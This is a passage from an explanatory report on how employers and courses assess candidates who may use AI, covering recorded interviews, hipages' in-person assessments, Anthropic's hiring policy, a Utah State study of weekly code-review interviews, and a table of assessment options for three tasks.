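These losses matter more when good applicants are scarce. A firm with 141 applications for each graduate role can lose half of them and still have plenty of strong candidates, but a small training programme with 30 applicants may not.

Recorded interviews can still be informative. In one experiment, a commercial AI tool scored transcripts of the recorded answers, and its scores predicted applicants' employment a year later at least twice as well as professional recruiters' scores did. This is a reason to keep the format, but the experiment didn't measure how many applicants had used AI to prepare their answers, and chatbots have improved a great deal since 2024.

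### Allowing AI and assessing how candidates use it

If people will use AI in the job, a test without it may measure the wrong skills. The Australian technology company hipages, which employs about 350 people, has replaced its take-home assessments with in-person ones but still encourages candidates to use AI. Its head of talent acquisition, Jason Lau, says in Human Resources Director's *Fake CVs, flooded inboxes* (2026) that "we want to see how they're using AI". In person, an assessor can see whether a candidate checks the AI's answer, notices a mistake or accepts whatever it produces, which a finished take-home answer doesn't show.

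Getting that information takes staff time, and Lau gives no figures on whether the company hires better employees with the new assessments. The example does show that an employer can supervise candidates without banning AI.

Other employers set different rules on AI use for different hiring stages. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* lets applicants use Claude to improve their application and prepare for interviews, but asks them to do take-home tests and live interviews without it unless told otherwise. The company made an exception for Hume's performance engineering test. Its general ban on AI in take-home tests relies on applicants choosing to obey, which is the weakness Corbin and colleagues describe.

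One objection to permitting AI is that the assessor no longer learns what a person can do alone. The University of Sydney answers that students who let AI do their open assignments will fail the secure ones later. This answer works when the institution will test the same people again. An employer that screens applicants only once needs to check their understanding during that screening.

*Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* describes an introductory programming course at Utah State University that tried to interview students about their code every week. In autumn 2025, its 96 students could use AI however they liked on their programming assignments. Within 48 hours of each deadline, they had to attend a 15-minute interview with the instructor or one of 11 trained teaching assistants. The interviewer first hid the code and asked about the problem and the student's plan,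 then asked the student to explain the program and run it on test cases.

The interview counted for 70% of the assignment mark and the program for 30%. Students who missed the interview got zero for the whole assignment. To make time for the interviews, the instructor dropped one of the three weekly classes and moved the lectures to videos that students watched at home.

The researchers compared average scores on two supervised exams with those on the same exams in 2023 and 2024, when the course had banned AI. Scores on the first exam were about 2% higher than in either earlier year. On the second, they were 0.15% lower than in 2023 and 1.8% higher than in 2024. None of these differences was statistically significant. Students spent about as long on their assignments and typed about as much as the 2024 class, even though they pasted larger blocks of code.

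These results are encouraging, but they don't show that AI use is harmless to learning. The researchers think some students were already using AI in 2024 despite the ban, so the comparison is probably between a class that used AI and one that used more of it. The switch to video lectures also happened at the same time as the interviews. The exams used multiple-choice and drag-and-drop questions, which can show whether students understand code but not whether they can write a program unaided.

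In an end-of-term survey, 90% of students said the interviews motivated them to understand their code, and 72% wanted the course to keep the interviews. The most common complaint, from 31 of 92 students, was that some assistants marked more harshly or asked harder questions than others. Thirteen complained that interviews ran over, including one that took about an hour and 20 minutes. The course has since made scheduling more flexible, worked to make assistants more consistent and stopped giving zero for a missed interview.

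At 15 minutes each, 96 interviews take 24 hours a week, or a little over two hours per assistant. The programme has since grown to more than 200 students with the same number of assistants, which means at least 50 hours a week, or about four and a half hours each. Five-minute interviews like those at the University of Washington would take 8 hours for the original class. A course could also interview a random fifth of its students each week, which would take about 5 hours for the original class and still give everyone a reason to prepare. The Utah State researchers didn't test random selection, so nobody knows how much of the benefit would remain.

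### Choosing for the three example tasks

The choice depends first on whether the person will need the skill without AI. A teaching assistant who helps students face to face will, but someone who answers their questions by email could reasonably use AI both to diagnose the problem and to word the reply, as long as they can tell when the AI is wrong.

The stakes and the number of candidates then determine how much supervision is worth paying for. When there are many candidates, the usual compromise is an unsupervised first round followed by a live round for the shortlist, as in the University of Washington's selection process. The live round limits the harm from AI use in the first round, but the shortlist has to be longer.

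If 30% of the 200 applicants in the earlier example use AI, the programme would have to interview about 80 people instead of 44 to meet the same number of qualified ones. At 15 minutes each, that takes 20 hours instead of 11. Nine extra hours of interviews could easily be less work than investigating flags, and the programme wouldn't have to accuse anyone. Interviewing all 200 would take 50 hours, but would give a chance to the qualified people who failed the first round.

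In the table below, stakes are high if the result decides a job, a place or a grade, and low if the assessment is for practice or a later check will confirm the result. "Few" means staff have time to see every candidate live.

| Unaided skill matters? | Stakes | Candidates | Teaching demo | Problem set | Debugging advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Low | Any number | Keep the recording and score how clearly the candidate teaches | Use it for practice and don't rank anyone on it | Keep the written reply, with an editing log if someone has time to review flags |
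| Yes | High | Few | Live lesson with a pupil's questions | Supervised test with new problems | Live office-hour simulation |
| Yes | High | Many | Recording first, then a live lesson for a long shortlist | Supervised test in large groups | Supervised written reply, then a live simulation for the shortlist |
| No | Low | Any number | Allow AI and score the lesson | Drop it | Allow AI and score how useful the reply is |
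| No | High | Few | Allow AI for planning, then ask the candidate to adapt the lesson live | Watch the candidate tackle a harder problem with AI | Watch the candidate use AI, then change the bug |
| No | High | Many | Allow AI, then question the shortlist about their lessons | Drop it, and test the shortlist on a harder problem with AI | Allow AI, then give the shortlist a new bug live |
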